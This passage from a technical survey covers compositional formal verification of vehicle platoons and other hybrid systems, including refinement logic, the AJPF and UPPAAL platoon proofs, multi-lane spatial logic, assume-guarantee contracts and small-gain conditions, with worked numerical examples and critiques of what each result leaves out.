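where β(ε) is what remains of the component's own error after one step and γ(3ε) bounds the effect of the wrong values. It plays a role similar to the small-gain conditions of contract-based proofs. When it holds, the noise-free network and its combined abstraction differ by at most 2ε, and random noise adds a further term.

The test case is heating in a ten-room building. The table gives the time in seconds to build an abstraction of all ten rooms, for different numbers of grid cells per room.

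| Cells per room | Room by room, then combined | Whole building at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 6.05 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 55 |
| 6 | 1.62 | 343 |

The compositional method is slower on coarse grids, but its time barely changes as the grid becomes finer. In a second test, with rooms in a ring and five cells per room, the direct method took 23 seconds for ten rooms and did not finish for twelve. The compositional method took 2 seconds for twelve rooms and 36 seconds for fourteen, so its time also grows with the number of rooms.

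The error guarantee is weaker than these times suggest, because its condition fails for the building as first described. For that building, β(ε) is 0.947ε and γ(3ε) is 2.928ε, so the left side is almost 3.9ε. Saharsh and colleagues state their final error bound for a changed building, with a heater in every room, a fifth of the original heat flow between neighbouring rooms, and more than 100 times the heat exchange with the outside. These changes reduce the left side to about 0.7ε. They studied the error with 190 cells per room, whereas the timed grids have at most six.

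Cars in a close platoon react strongly to each other, so they may resemble the original building more than the changed one. The guarantee also concerns mean temperatures over many random runs. A safe mean gap would not be enough for a platoon, because cars could still collide on individual journeys.

All these constructions require the engineer to know the equations of motion. Samari and colleagues review methods that build abstractions from measured data instead. For methods that sample the states on a grid, the number of samples needed typically grows exponentially with the number of variables. For large networks, researchers therefore collect data from each component and look for conditions under which the components' separate guarantees can be combined.

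### Refinement proofs for controllers

An engineer who has proved an idealised controller safe may not want to repeat the whole proof for the software that runs in the car. Differential refinement logic makes it possible to prove instead that the detailed controller does nothing the idealised one could not do. The logic describes systems as hybrid programs, which combine assignments, choices, tests, loops and differential equations. The formula [α]p means that p holds after every run of program α, and α ≤ β means that every state α can reach from the current state is one β can reach too. Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, include this axiom:

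if α ≤ β, then [β]p implies [α]p

This is the preservation result for simulation relations in the form of a proof rule.

One example is a car that has to stop before a wall. The idealised controller is event-triggered, meaning it always acts before the car leaves a specified set of states. The realistic controller is time-triggered and acts at least once every T seconds. The event-triggered controller is easier to verify, but no real computer can guarantee a reaction at exactly the right moment. So the engineer proves the event-triggered car safe and then proves that the time-triggered car refines it.

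Let the specified set contain the states from which the car can still stop. At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. The event-triggered controller may let the car accelerate until exactly 40 metres remain. Suppose the time-triggered controller acts every 0.1 seconds and now lets the car accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The car covers 2.01 metres before the next decision and then needs 40.80 metres to stop. For the refinement proof to succeed, the time-triggered controller must therefore permit this acceleration only when at least 42.81 metres remain.

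For programs that repeat a control decision followed by continuous motion, the proof has two parts. The first shows that the abstract controller could make any decision the detailed controller makes. The second shows that, after any such decision, the detailed motion is also possible in the abstract system. If the controllers contain no loops, the first part reduces to arithmetic with real numbers, so an algorithm can always decide it. The second part reduces to a formula without refinements, which an algorithm can decide when, for example, the differential equations have polynomial solutions. Prebet and Platzer proved that this approach succeeds whenever the refinement holds, provided that an algorithm can decide the second part and that running the abstract controller twice has the same effect as running it once.

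They added the core of the logic to the theorem prover KeYmaera X in about 300 lines of code, but left the automatic decision procedure for future work.

In their version of the logic, one differential equation refines another only if both give the same rates of change throughout the motion. Refinement is therefore better suited to changing the controller than to replacing complicated motion with simple bounds. It also preserves safety but not liveness. For example, a controller that always brakes refines the event-triggered one and inherits its safety proof.

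## Verifying decisions, timing and road space with separate tools

An engineer can also make several simplified models of one system, each with only the details needed to answer one kind of question. For example, a model of a car's decision code is enough to check whether the car ever changes lane without permission, while a model of how long each manoeuvre takes is enough to check how long the car needs to join a platoon. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues used a different tool for each kind of question and proved a theorem that combines the answers. The longer journal version, published under the same title in 2017, also describes how to derive one of the models from the code.

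### How a car joins and leaves

A professional driver controls the lead vehicle, and the vehicles behind it drive automatically. A car that wants to join in front of a platoon member X goes through these steps:

1. It sends the leader a request that names the position it wants.
2. If the platoon is not yet at its maximum length, the leader orders X to drop back.
3. When X reports a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends the joining car its agreement.
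4. The joining car's human driver changes lane.
5. Automatic speed control takes over, and the car approaches the vehicle in front.
6. Once it is within 20 metres, automatic steering takes over and the car reports to the leader.
7. The leader orders X to close up to about 5 metres, and then confirms that the car has joined.

A car that joins at the rear needs no gap. The 20-metre test matters mainly for such a car, because a car inside a 17-metre gap is always less than 20 metres from the vehicle in front.

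To leave, a member asks the leader and waits for authorisation. It then drops back to the maximum spacing, switches speed and steering to manual, changes lane and reports to the leader.

The leader handles only one request at a time. If it handled two at once, one car could drop back to leave while the car behind it dropped back to let another car in. If the leaving car went first, the two gaps would become one very large gap, and the platoon might close it while the joining car was moving in.

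### The agent program

Feedback controllers written in MATLAB control each vehicle's speed and steering. A program called the abstraction agent turns their stream of measurements into simple facts, such as "the lane change is complete", and turns commands into inputs for the controllers. The decision-making agent uses these facts to choose what to do.

Both agents are written in Gwendolen, a language whose programs consist of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored fact from a sensor, a message or the program's own reasoning. A goal is something the program should bring about. A plan has a trigger, a condition on the current beliefs and goals, and a list of actions. The program therefore records a reason for every choice, and an engineer can verify both.

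Six plans serve the goal of joining:

| What the agent believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The leader has not agreed | Sets speed and steering to manual, sends a request, waits for agreement |
| The leader has agreed, but the car has not changed lane | Keeps manual control, starts the lane change, waits for it to finish |
| The car is in the lane but too far back | Switches on automatic speed control, waits until the car is close enough |
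| The car is close enough and only its speed is automatic | Switches on automatic steering |
| The car is close enough and both controls are manual | Switches on both automatic controls |
| Both controls are automatic, but the leader has not confirmed | Reports success, waits for confirmation |

The agent keeps the goal until it believes it has joined. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the first plan applies again, and the car returns to manual control and sends a new request. The program has a fixed set of plans.

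### Checking the decision code

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a program model checker. It runs the agent program itself and explores every sequence of decisions the program can make with the inputs it may receive. The same agent program drove small outdoor rovers and cars in a racing simulator, so it did not have to be translated into a separate model, which could have introduced errors.

Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to verify properties such as these:

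- The car does not start to change lane unless it believes that the leader has agreed.
- It does not switch to automatic speed control unless it believes that the leader has agreed and that it has changed lane.
- It does not switch to automatic steering unless it believes that it is close enough to the vehicle in front.
- It does not give up automatic control in order to leave unless it believes that the leader has agreed.
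- If the leader agrees and the car is not yet in the lane, it eventually starts the lane change.

These properties are about the program's beliefs, so if a faulty sensor reports that the lane change is complete, the program can satisfy all of them and still switch on automatic speed control in the wrong lane.

The property about leaving also does not include the gap. Kamali and colleagues explain that the leader agrees only after the gap is open, but in their description of the protocol, the car opens the gap after the leader has agreed. The property ensures an open gap only if the leader waits for the gap to open before agreeing.

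The formulas for most of these properties are weaker than the English wording. The one for lane changes requires only that if the car *never* believes it has agreement, it never changes lane. A run in which the car changes lane before receiving agreement therefore satisfies the formula. AJPF would still catch this behaviour if the simulated surroundings can withhold agreement forever. The program's decision to change lane cannot depend on whether agreement comes later, so the car would also change lane in a run where agreement never comes, which violates the formula.

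The result therefore depends on the inputs that AJPF tries. Trying all combinations of sensor readings and messages was infeasible, so Kamali and colleagues supplied two small automata that produce only plausible inputs. The first version of the vehicle automaton reported success after every lane change, so the verification did not reveal that the agent program had no plans for a failed one. The researchers discovered the problem in simulation and corrected both the automaton and the program.

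Kamali and colleagues reported in 2016 that the AJPF verification took about 12 hours. The journal version gives about 20 minutes with plausible inputs, although its conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some properties. Both figures are for a single agent, and checking a whole platoon this way was infeasible.

### Checking the timing

AJPF cannot measure time, so Kamali and colleagues modelled the platoon as timed automata and checked it with UPPAAL. Their model has a leader and three other vehicles. Each of these three has one automaton for the agent's messages and commands and another for the vehicle's responses. Changing lane takes 15 to 25 seconds, and changing the spacing or approaching the vehicle in front each takes 5 to 15 seconds. Switching the steering between manual and automatic takes no time.

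UPPAAL verified that a car receives the leader's agreement only after X has opened the gap, that a request always leads to X opening the gap, and that X has closed up again when joining is complete. It also verified that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. Checking these properties took less than 3 seconds. Kamali and colleagues attribute this speed to the leader's rule of handling one request at a time, which leaves few possible orders of events.

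The time limits do not match the action times in the paper. Joining requires opening the gap, changing lane, approaching and closing the gap, which takes 30 to 70 seconds in total. Leaving requires opening a gap and changing lane, which takes 20 to 40 seconds. A 30-second join would violate the verified property. Both time limits would match exactly if changing the spacing took 15 to 25 seconds, so the model that UPPAAL checked probably used that longer time.

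The timed model also allows a lane change to fail. If the leader receives no message within the longest time the steps should take, it orders X to close the gap. This is safe if the driver has given up, but a driver who is late could move into the gap while X is closing it. This caused the collision in the earlier example, where the leader had a 10-second limit. None of the properties that Kamali and colleagues list rules out such a collision, so safety would depend on X's distance control.

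### The theorem that combines the results

For two vehicles, the whole system is

V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the agent programs, V₁ and V₂ are the vehicles' control systems and surroundings, C is the communication between them, and ∥ stands for parallel composition. A prime marks a simplified version. V′ and C′ have no time limits, and A′ keeps the agent's inputs and outputs but not its beliefs and goals. Let φₐ be a property of the agents' beliefs and actions, and φₜ a property of timing. The whole system satisfies both if

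- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ satisfies φₐ;
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ satisfies φₐ;
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ satisfies φₜ.

AJPF checks the two conditions on φₐ, and UPPAAL checks the one on φₜ. The proof starts from V′ and C′, which are over-approximations because removing time limits only adds behaviour. φₐ therefore also holds with the real V and C. It still holds when the other vehicle is added, because φₐ concerns each agent's own beliefs. The simplified agents have the same timing as the real ones, so φₜ also holds with the real agents.

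The theorem requires that no formula mix time and belief. Neither tool can check a formula such as "within two seconds of the last message, the agent believes that the radio has failed", because AJPF has no clock and the UPPAAL model has no beliefs. Engineers can often replace the belief with an action, which gives a formula that UPPAAL can check, such as "within two seconds, the car warns its driver".

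The agents must also have no timing of their own. Kamali and colleagues justify this by noting that agents compute quickly. But a Gwendolen program rereads its sensors and messages between steps of a plan, and each cycle takes time. A tenth of a second hardly matters when joining takes a minute. If the agent had to decide on emergency braking at 30 metres per second, the same delay would use up 3 metres of the gap. An engineer could account for this by adding a bounded delay to A′.

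The requirement that A′ match the code is harder to meet. If the code can send a message that A′ cannot, UPPAAL may verify a timing property that the real platoon violates. In 2016 the researchers built A′ by hand, wrote formulas describing its behaviour without the timing, and used AJPF to verify that the code satisfies them. The code could still differ from A′ in ways the formulas don't express.

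The journal version derives the model from the code. AJPF's exploration produced 1,396 states. An algorithm removed the agent's internal beliefs, deleted 650 states that then contained nothing visible from outside, and merged equivalent states. Further reductions left 34 states. One of these reductions, as described, merges states whose successors look the same from outside. Those successors may still behave differently later, so the merging could remove some of the code's behaviour from the model.

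The researchers then adapted the result by hand into an automaton with 29 modes, partly because AJPF can record a new belief and an action in a single state, while UPPAAL needs a separate jump for each. AJPF also explored the code with only plausible inputs and no failed messages, so the derived model lacks anything the code does only when inputs are implausible or messages fail.

### What the platoon study left out

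None of the listed properties involves position or speed. In the UPPAAL model, "the gap is open" is a flag that the vehicle sets after some seconds. The study therefore shows that the vehicles take the right steps in the right order, but not that they never collide. Kamali and colleagues assume that the control systems work and leave checking them to engineering analysis and tests. Bernardeschi and colleagues later added the vehicle dynamics and control laws to the UPPAAL model, but obtained statistical estimates instead of proofs.

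The study also assumes reliable radio. The platoon is supposed to tolerate a short communication delay and dissolve after a long one, but the verified program contains neither procedure, so the vehicles' decisions after a radio failure are unverified. When the researchers considered adding the procedures, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property.

### Claims and reservations of road space

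In the 2017 model, a lane change is a single action that succeeds or fails, and there is no other traffic. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) also models the space that a car moves into. It uses multi-lane spatial logic, which was developed for motorways in *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011).

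Each car has a reservation, which is the space it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. It may also have a claim on a neighbouring lane, which works like a turn signal. The formula re(c) describes a stretch of lane that car c has reserved, cl(c) one that it has claimed, and ⟨φ⟩ says that φ holds somewhere in the part of the road under consideration. For a car called ego, safety means that no other car's reservation overlaps its own:

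¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

A potential collision with car c means that ego's claim overlaps c's reservation or claim:

c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

To change lane, a car first claims the space beside it. If a collision is possible, the car withdraws the claim. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation, moves over while holding space in both lanes, and then gives up the old lane. If two cars move towards the same middle lane from opposite sides, their claims overlap before either has reserved anything. Hilscher and colleagues note that the earlier California safety proof did not cover two cars entering the same lane.

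Their proof assumes that all reservations are separate at the start and that every car uses both this lane-change controller and a distance controller that keeps reservations separate while the cars drive, accelerate and brake. Claiming a lane, withdrawing a claim and giving up a lane add no reserved space. The only remaining action that could create an overlap is turning a claim into a reservation, and the lane-change controller allows this only if the claim overlaps nothing. So every action preserves safety. The argument compares only two cars at a time and holds for any number of cars.

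This controller needs to know the stopping distances of other cars. A car that sees only their physical size might miss a fast car approaching from behind, whose stopping distance already reaches into the claimed space. In a second version of the controller, the car therefore broadcasts a request for help. A car behind it in the target lane, which knows its own stopping distance, checks for free space and answers yes or no. If no car answers within a time limit, the first car may move over only if it sees no possible helper behind it. The proof holds only if the first car can see at least as far as the stopping distance of the fastest car with the weakest brakes.

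### Adding road space to the platoon proof

Kamali, Linker and Fisher put a spatial controller between the agent program and the vehicle's steering. When the agent orders a lane change, the spatial controller claims space in the new lane and waits a limited time for any potential collision to clear. It then either reserves the space and starts the manoeuvre, or aborts and informs the agent. The agent still exchanges the same sequences of commands and replies, so they did not have to run AJPF again. In each check, they kept simplified versions of the other components instead of replacing them with contracts.

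For UPPAAL they reduced the road to a very small automaton. A potential collision can appear whenever some vehicle holds a claim, and it lasts for some time greater than zero. With this model they checked four proof obligations for a leader and four vehicles:

- the system never deadlocks, meaning that it never reaches a state where nothing more can happen;
- it is possible for a vehicle to join and to leave;
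- joining and leaving still take 50 to 90 and 30 to 50 seconds;
- the new controller adds no communication to other parts of the system.

UPPAAL verified the first three obligations. The time limits stayed the same because the old upper limit for changing lane already includes the wait for free space. The fourth obligation holds by construction, since the new messages pass only between the spatial controller and the vehicle's continuous controller.

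UPPAAL also verified that no potential collision exists while a car is changing lane. This nearly follows from the road model itself, because a potential collision requires a claim, and a car changing lane has already turned its claim into a reservation.

In the 2017 model, a lane change could fail at any time because the human driver might make a mistake. The 2018 model, which adds the spatial controller, replaces this with failures caused by a potential collision, so it no longer seems to cover drivers who fail for other reasons.

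To show that cars don't collide, Kamali and colleagues reused a proof from Linker's *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2017), which formalised the logic in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and proved that reservations stay separate if the cars obey certain rules. The platoon's spatial controller obeys the lane-change rule because it never turns a claim into a reservation during a potential collision. The other components can only restrict the controller further, so the whole platoon also obeys the rule and the safety proof applies.

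It applies only if all cars, including those outside the platoon, follow the rule and keep their distance. Kamali and colleagues do not elaborate on the distance assumption, but it rules out most causes of a rear-end collision: late braking, sensor errors and lost messages.

The definition of a reservation is also a problem for platoons. The car in the earlier wall example needed 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so its reservation would extend 40 metres ahead. At the normal platoon gap of 5 metres, every follower's reservation overlaps the vehicle in front. By the logic's definition, the platoon is then unsafe from the start, and the proof does not apply to it.

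An engineer could define shorter reservations, because the proof never uses their length. But a car would then no longer be guaranteed to stop within its own space regardless of what the vehicle ahead did. The distance assumption would also have to specify that the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than the follower can match and that the follower reacts in time.

### Which results survive the simplification

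The simplified road is an over-approximation, so any property that holds in all of its runs also holds in the detailed model. The time limits for joining and leaving and the separation of reservations are properties of this kind. Kamali and colleagues proved the separation of reservations without using the simplified road.

Freedom from deadlock does not carry over from the simplified model to the real system. Suppose the simplified agent can return to its idle state after an aborted lane change, but the real program has no plan for this case, as was true of the first version of the agent. UPPAAL would find no deadlock, but the real system would get stuck. The results that a vehicle *can* join and *can* leave do not carry over either, because the successful run may exist only in the simplified model.

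Properties that require something to happen eventually may also fail to carry over to the detailed system. UPPAAL verified that if a potential collision persists after the waiting time, the attempt to join or leave fails and the agent registers the failure. If the detailed system can get stuck before that point, the property is false for that system even though every run of the simplified model satisfies it. Kamali and colleagues' proof for timed properties compares the runs of the two models, but does not show that the detailed system never gets stuck.

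Matching A′ more closely to the code would not be enough to fix this, because the simplified road also allows behaviour that the real road does not. On the simplified road, a potential collision can disappear at any moment, whereas a real lorry may drive alongside the platoon for many kilometres.

### Later work on spatial logic

Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, checked the 2011 lane-change controller and found that it was safe but could fail to make progress. Two cars could endlessly claim the same space and withdraw without any time passing, so a third car with a clear road never got a turn. Requiring a wait after each claim solved this, but the two cars could still block each other forever. Schwammberger therefore added a wait of 1 to 4 time units after a failed attempt. UPPAAL then verified that every car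 eventually changes lane.

In this model all cars drive at the same constant speed, so rear-end collisions are impossible. Even with this simplification, the check took 2.7 seconds for three cars and 1,025 seconds for four, and did not finish within a day for five. Each extra lane added only about 0.05 seconds. The platoon study avoided much of this growth because the platoon's leader allows only one manoeuvre at a time, whereas Schwammberger's cars act independently.

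The logic also limits what a program can decide. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) notes that the original logic is undecidable but becomes decidable when restricted to a finite set of cars. *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2015) adds lengths, such as braking distances, and proves that this extension is also undecidable, although a person can still construct proofs in it. *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information* (2017) proves that a program can always decide whether a formula holds throughout a given sequence of traffic events.

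Researchers have also extended the logic to new kinds of traffic. An urban version describes crossings, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) extends it to express traffic rules for junctions. In *A Multi-Agent Spatial Logic for Scenario-Based Decision Modeling and Verification*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) adapted the logic to truck platoons on a sea bridge near Shanghai. They added directions such as "north-east of the second truck" and a way to combine what several trucks observe, and used UPPAAL to verify safety when a human-driven vehicle joins the platoon. They class any gap of up to 5 metres as dangerous and requiring hard braking, whereas about 5 metres is the normal spacing in Kamali and colleagues' protocol.

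*MakSafe* (2026) also checks road-safety rules by reasoning about zones of road space. It represents a road network as a graph of connected lanes and examines the points where a vehicle's actions require a decision, instead of sampling the traffic at regular intervals.

### Checking agent programs since the platoon study

Researchers still use AJPF for programs made of beliefs, goals and plans. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), it checks an agent that serves as a robot's safety function. AJPF scales poorly to large programs, so it helps that it has to explore only this agent and not the rest of the robot's software. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends Gwendolen and AJPF for a robot's high-level decisions. The check runs before the robot is deployed, so it does not slow the robot down. The paper also suggests translating the verified formulas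 into ordinary language so people without training in logic can judge whether they express the right requirements.

An agent based on a large language model has no fixed list of plans for AJPF to explore. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to model such an agent. An engineer can build the model from records of the agent's plans, but the records may not include everything the agent could do, so the model can pass a safety check even though the agent could produce a dangerous plan. Alternatively, the engineer can define the possible states and actions in advance and assume that the language model may choose any of those actions. If the definition includes every action the agent can take, the model is an over-approximation, and a proof of safety also applies to the real agent. However, the proof cannot assume that the language model chooses sensibly, so the surrounding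 software has to block every dangerous action.

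## Deriving the safety of the whole from contracts on its parts

Kamali and colleagues first verified the platoon's decisions on the assumption that vehicles change lanes safely, and later added a separately verified controller to make that assumption true. A contract states this division of work explicitly. It consists of a guarantee about how a component behaves and an assumption about its surroundings under which the guarantee holds. An engineer can then verify each component using only its assumptions about the others.

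Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement Meets Hybrid Systems*, use the basic rule. For components H₁ and H₂, a safety property P and an assumption A, it has two premises:

- H₁ ∥ A satisfies P;
- H₂ satisfies A.

If both hold, H₁ ∥ H₂ satisfies P. The first premise replaces H₂ with A, which can be much simpler.

Let H₂ be a lead car and H₁ its follower, and let P be the property that the gap between them never falls below 5 metres. The assumption A is that the leader drives at 20 metres per second or more. The follower checks the gap every half second. If the gap is at least 8 metres, the follower drives at 20 to 26 metres per second until the next check. Otherwise, it drives at exactly 20 metres per second until then. For simplicity, we assume its speed changes instantly.

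If the gap is at least 8 metres at a check, it shrinks at no more than 6 metres per second, which is at most 3 metres before the next check, so at least 5 metres remain. If the gap is between 5 and 8 metres, the follower is no faster than the leader, so the gap cannot shrink. The follower therefore satisfies P if it starts at least 5 metres behind. The leader's proof concerns only its own speed.

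An engineer can replace the leader with any vehicle that never drives slower than 20 metres per second, without repeating the follower's proof. A leader that slows to 19 breaks the assumption, and a follower 5 metres behind, still driving at 20, would hit it after five seconds. The follower also never drives slower than 20, so it satisfies the assumption for the car behind it, and the same proof works for every car in the line.

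### When each part relies on the other

In this example only the follower relies on the other car. Suppose instead that each of two cars has the contract "if the other car drives at 20 or more, this car does too". Both contracts hold if each car copies the other's current speed. But they don't guarantee that the cars always drive at 20 or more, because they also hold when both cars drive at 10, since neither contract's assumption is then true.

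The usual repair requires each assumption to hold only up to the previous step. Each car must start at 20 or more, and must drive at 20 or more at every later step if the other car has done so at all earlier steps. If either car ever drove below 20, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both cars would have driven at 20 or more until then, so their contracts would require them to do so at this step too, which is a contradiction.

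A car satisfies the repaired contract if it copies the speed the other car had one step ago, but not if it copies the other car's current speed, because the other car might drop to 10 at that step.

This argument works for safety properties, because every violation has a first moment, but not for liveness properties. For example, if the leader opens a gap only after the joining car signals, and the joining car signals only after the gap opens, both can wait forever without either violating its contract at any step.

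### What continuous time adds

Continuous time has no previous moment. A contract can instead require the guarantee to hold up to time t whenever the assumption has held up to time t, as in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023). But this is not always enough. Take two quantities that start at 0 and obey

x' = √y and y' = √x

If either x or y stays at 0, so does the other. Yet x = y = t²/4 also satisfies both equations, so both can leave 0 together. Both contracts hold, but there is no first moment at which either quantity is above 0, so the argument about the earliest violation fails.

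*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) distinguishes weak satisfaction, the requirement just described, from strong satisfaction. Under strong satisfaction, the guarantee must last slightly longer than the assumption. Weak satisfaction is enough when influence runs in one direction, as when each car reacts only to the car ahead, but feedback loops need strong satisfaction. The proof in *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses a fixed interval δ as the extra time, so it can advance one interval at a time, as it would in discrete steps.

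A safety margin can provide this extra time. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022), a component satisfies its contract strongly if it would stay safe even with a small disturbance added to its motion. This requires the safe set to include its boundary and the rates of change to be locally Lipschitz, meaning a small change in the state changes the rates by at most a proportional amount. The square root fails this condition at 0, where its slope is infinite.

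### Hybrid input/output automata

Parts that work alone can also form a model in which time cannot pass when they are combined. Suppose each of two cars must always drive 1 metre per second faster than the other. No two speeds satisfy both rules, so time cannot pass in the combined model. Every no-collision property about times after the start then holds, but only because the model never reaches those times, so the result is no evidence that real cars are safe.

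Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager use essentially this example in *Hybrid I/O Automata* to explain why composition needs extra conditions. A hybrid input/output automaton is a hybrid automaton whose external variables and events are divided into inputs and outputs. Only one component may control each output. A component must accept every input event in every state. It must also handle any change in its input variables over time, either by following the change to the end or by interrupting with an event of its own.

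One of their examples is a vehicle that follows a suggested acceleration to within an error ε. A controller reads the speed every d seconds and suggests an acceleration a such that

speed + (a + ε)d ≤ the speed limit

If the speed limit is 25 metres per second, readings arrive every 0.1 seconds, and a car's actual acceleration can exceed the suggested one by up to 0.5 metres per second squared, then a car travelling at 24.9 metres per second may receive a suggested acceleration of at most 0.5. With the worst error, it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and reaches exactly 25 metres per second by the next reading.

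One automaton implements another if all its externally visible behaviours are also behaviours of the other. For example, a vehicle with a smaller error implements one with a larger error. Lynch and colleagues proved that replacing a component with one that implements it produces a combined system that implements the original system. The speed limit therefore still holds when a more precise vehicle replaces the original. But a component that stops time has hardly any behaviour and can implement almost anything, so the theorem is useful only if time can still pass.

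Two hybrid input/output automata can always be combined if only one of them affects the other. If each affects the other, they can still be combined if one of them can keep its outputs unchanged during continuous motion, however its inputs change. The controller above meets this condition because it holds its suggestion constant between readings, but neither of the two cars that try to outpace each other does.

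A component could still block time by performing infinitely many events within a finite period. A component is receptive if it can choose its own steps to avoid this, whatever its environment does. Alur and Henzinger describe receptiveness as a game that the component must be able to win against its environment, and give an exponential-time algorithm that decides whether a timed component is receptive.

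Some physical connections have no natural direction from input to output. In a model of a LEGO car that follows a black tape, the chassis and the two treads determine one another's motion, so none of them is a hybrid input/output automaton on its own, and Lynch and colleagues had to combine them into one component. A reachability computation then showed that the car never leaves the tape or moves backward if it starts forward at an angle of at most 45 degrees. Mechanically coupled vehicles would probably need to be combined in the same way, whereas cars that influence each other through sensors and radio have clear inputs and outputs.

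### Contracts for values that change between readings

A fixed bound such as "at least 20 metres per second" excludes an emergency stop. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018), in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, developed more flexible contracts for components that exchange values from time to time:

- a global contract keeps a value within a fixed range;
- a change contract limits how much a value can differ from the previous one;
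- a rate contract limits this difference according to how much time has passed.

A rate contract between a leader and a follower sets limits on the leader's braking and acceleration. If the leader is driving at 30 metres per second and can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, then 0.1 seconds later its speed is at least 29.4 metres per second and it has moved at least 2.97 metres. The follower can plan for this without knowing how the leader decides when to brake, and the contract still allows the leader to brake to a standstill.

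Each component repeats a cycle in which it stores the previous values, its controller makes a decision, its continuous motion runs for some time, and it reads new inputs. To verify one component, the engineer lets the inputs take any values that the assumptions allow and proves that, after any number of cycles, the component meets its own safety condition and its output guarantees. Müller and colleagues carry out these proofs in KeYmaera X.

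Their main example is a robot that receives advice on its speed by remote control and measures the position of a moving obstacle. If the obstacle's speed is at most S and the robot makes a decision at least every ε seconds, the robot follows advice to drive at speed d only when the obstacle is more than (d + S)ε ahead, and otherwise stops. With speeds of 3 and 2 metres per second and a decision every 0.2 seconds, this distance is 1 metre. The proof shows that the robot never touches the obstacle while moving, but the obstacle may still hit a stationary robot.

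When the engineer connects two components, a further proof must show that the output guarantee of one implies the input assumption of the other. An output that is at most 5 may feed an input that must be at most 10, but not one that must be at most 2. The connection may also add an error. If a sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, a stationary obstacle can appear to move 0.2 metres, because one reading may be too low and the next too high. If the robot's contract assumes exact readings, the proof fails, and the engineer has to allow for the error and verify the robot again.

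If all these proofs succeed, the combined system satisfies every component's safety condition and guarantees. Components can depend on each other in a loop because inputs arrive only at the end of a cycle, and a guarantee about the current cycle can rely only on values from earlier ones. A shared clock ensures that all components move for the same length of time. Otherwise, a proof could combine 0.1 seconds of the leader's motion with 0.5 seconds of the follower's.

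The contracts account for how long ago a reading arrived, but they assume that transmission takes no time. To include a permission message that spends 7 seconds in transit, the engineer would have to model the channel as well. Brieger and colleagues' logic, the subject of the next section, builds assumptions about communication into the formulas. Müller and colleagues' components also share no changing variables, so they cannot influence each other continuously between readings.

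Müller and colleagues compared their method with proofs about a single combined model. Manual steps are commands a person had to give the prover.

| System | Contracts, seconds | Single model, seconds | Contracts, manual steps | Single model, manual steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 189 | 1,934 | 0 | 0 |
| Train and speed-limit controller | 914 | 15,306 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot and obstacle on a plane | 718 | 902 | 31 | 96 |
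| Leader and follower cars | 753 | 568 | 50 | 131 |

The paper reports a total of 873 seconds for the train, but the individual times add up to 914. For the two cars, contracts reduced the manual work by more than half, although the prover took a third longer. The single model was already small, and the contracts add variables for the clock and for earlier values. All four systems have only two or three components, so the results do not show how the saving changes in a longer platoon.

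The engineer has to write the contracts, but KeYmaera X constructs the combined proof from the component proofs using its existing rules. A mistake in the program that assembles the combined proof therefore cannot make the prover accept a false result.

### Lyapunov functions and the small-gain condition

For components that influence each other continuously, an engineer can state contracts as inequalities between Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere. If it keeps decreasing, the system settles at the desired state.

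Suppose two neighbouring cars each react to the other's spacing error. Let V₁ and V₂ be the sizes of their errors in metres, and suppose the controllers ensure that

V₁' ≤ −a₁V₁ + b₁V₂ and V₂' ≤ −a₂V₂ + b₂V₁

Here a₁ measures how quickly the first car corrects its own error, and b₁ how strongly the other car's error disturbs it. The first car's contract is to keep V₁ at or below a limit c₁ as long as V₂ is at or below c₂. It can do so with a margin if V₁ must fall whenever it reaches its limit, which requires a₁c₁ > b₁c₂. The second car similarly requires a₂c₂ > b₂c₁. Positive limits that satisfy both requirements exist exactly when

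(b₁/a₁)(b₂/a₂) < 1

This is the small-gain condition. Each fraction is a gain, which measures how much of one car's error can pass to the other. The line V₁ = c₁ is also a barrier that the first car cannot cross while the second meets its guarantee.

Let a₁ = a₂ = 1, b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 0.8. The product is 0.4, so the condition holds. A limit of 1 metre works for both cars, because an error of 1 metre shrinks by at least 0.5 metres per second in the first car and at least 0.2 in the second. If both errors start below 1 metre, a planned gap of 5 metres never falls below 4.

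With b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the condition fails. The first car needs c₁ to be more than 0.8c₂, and the second then needs c₂ to be more than 1.2c₂, which is impossible. If the inequalities describe the motion exactly, the errors can grow by about 10% per second.

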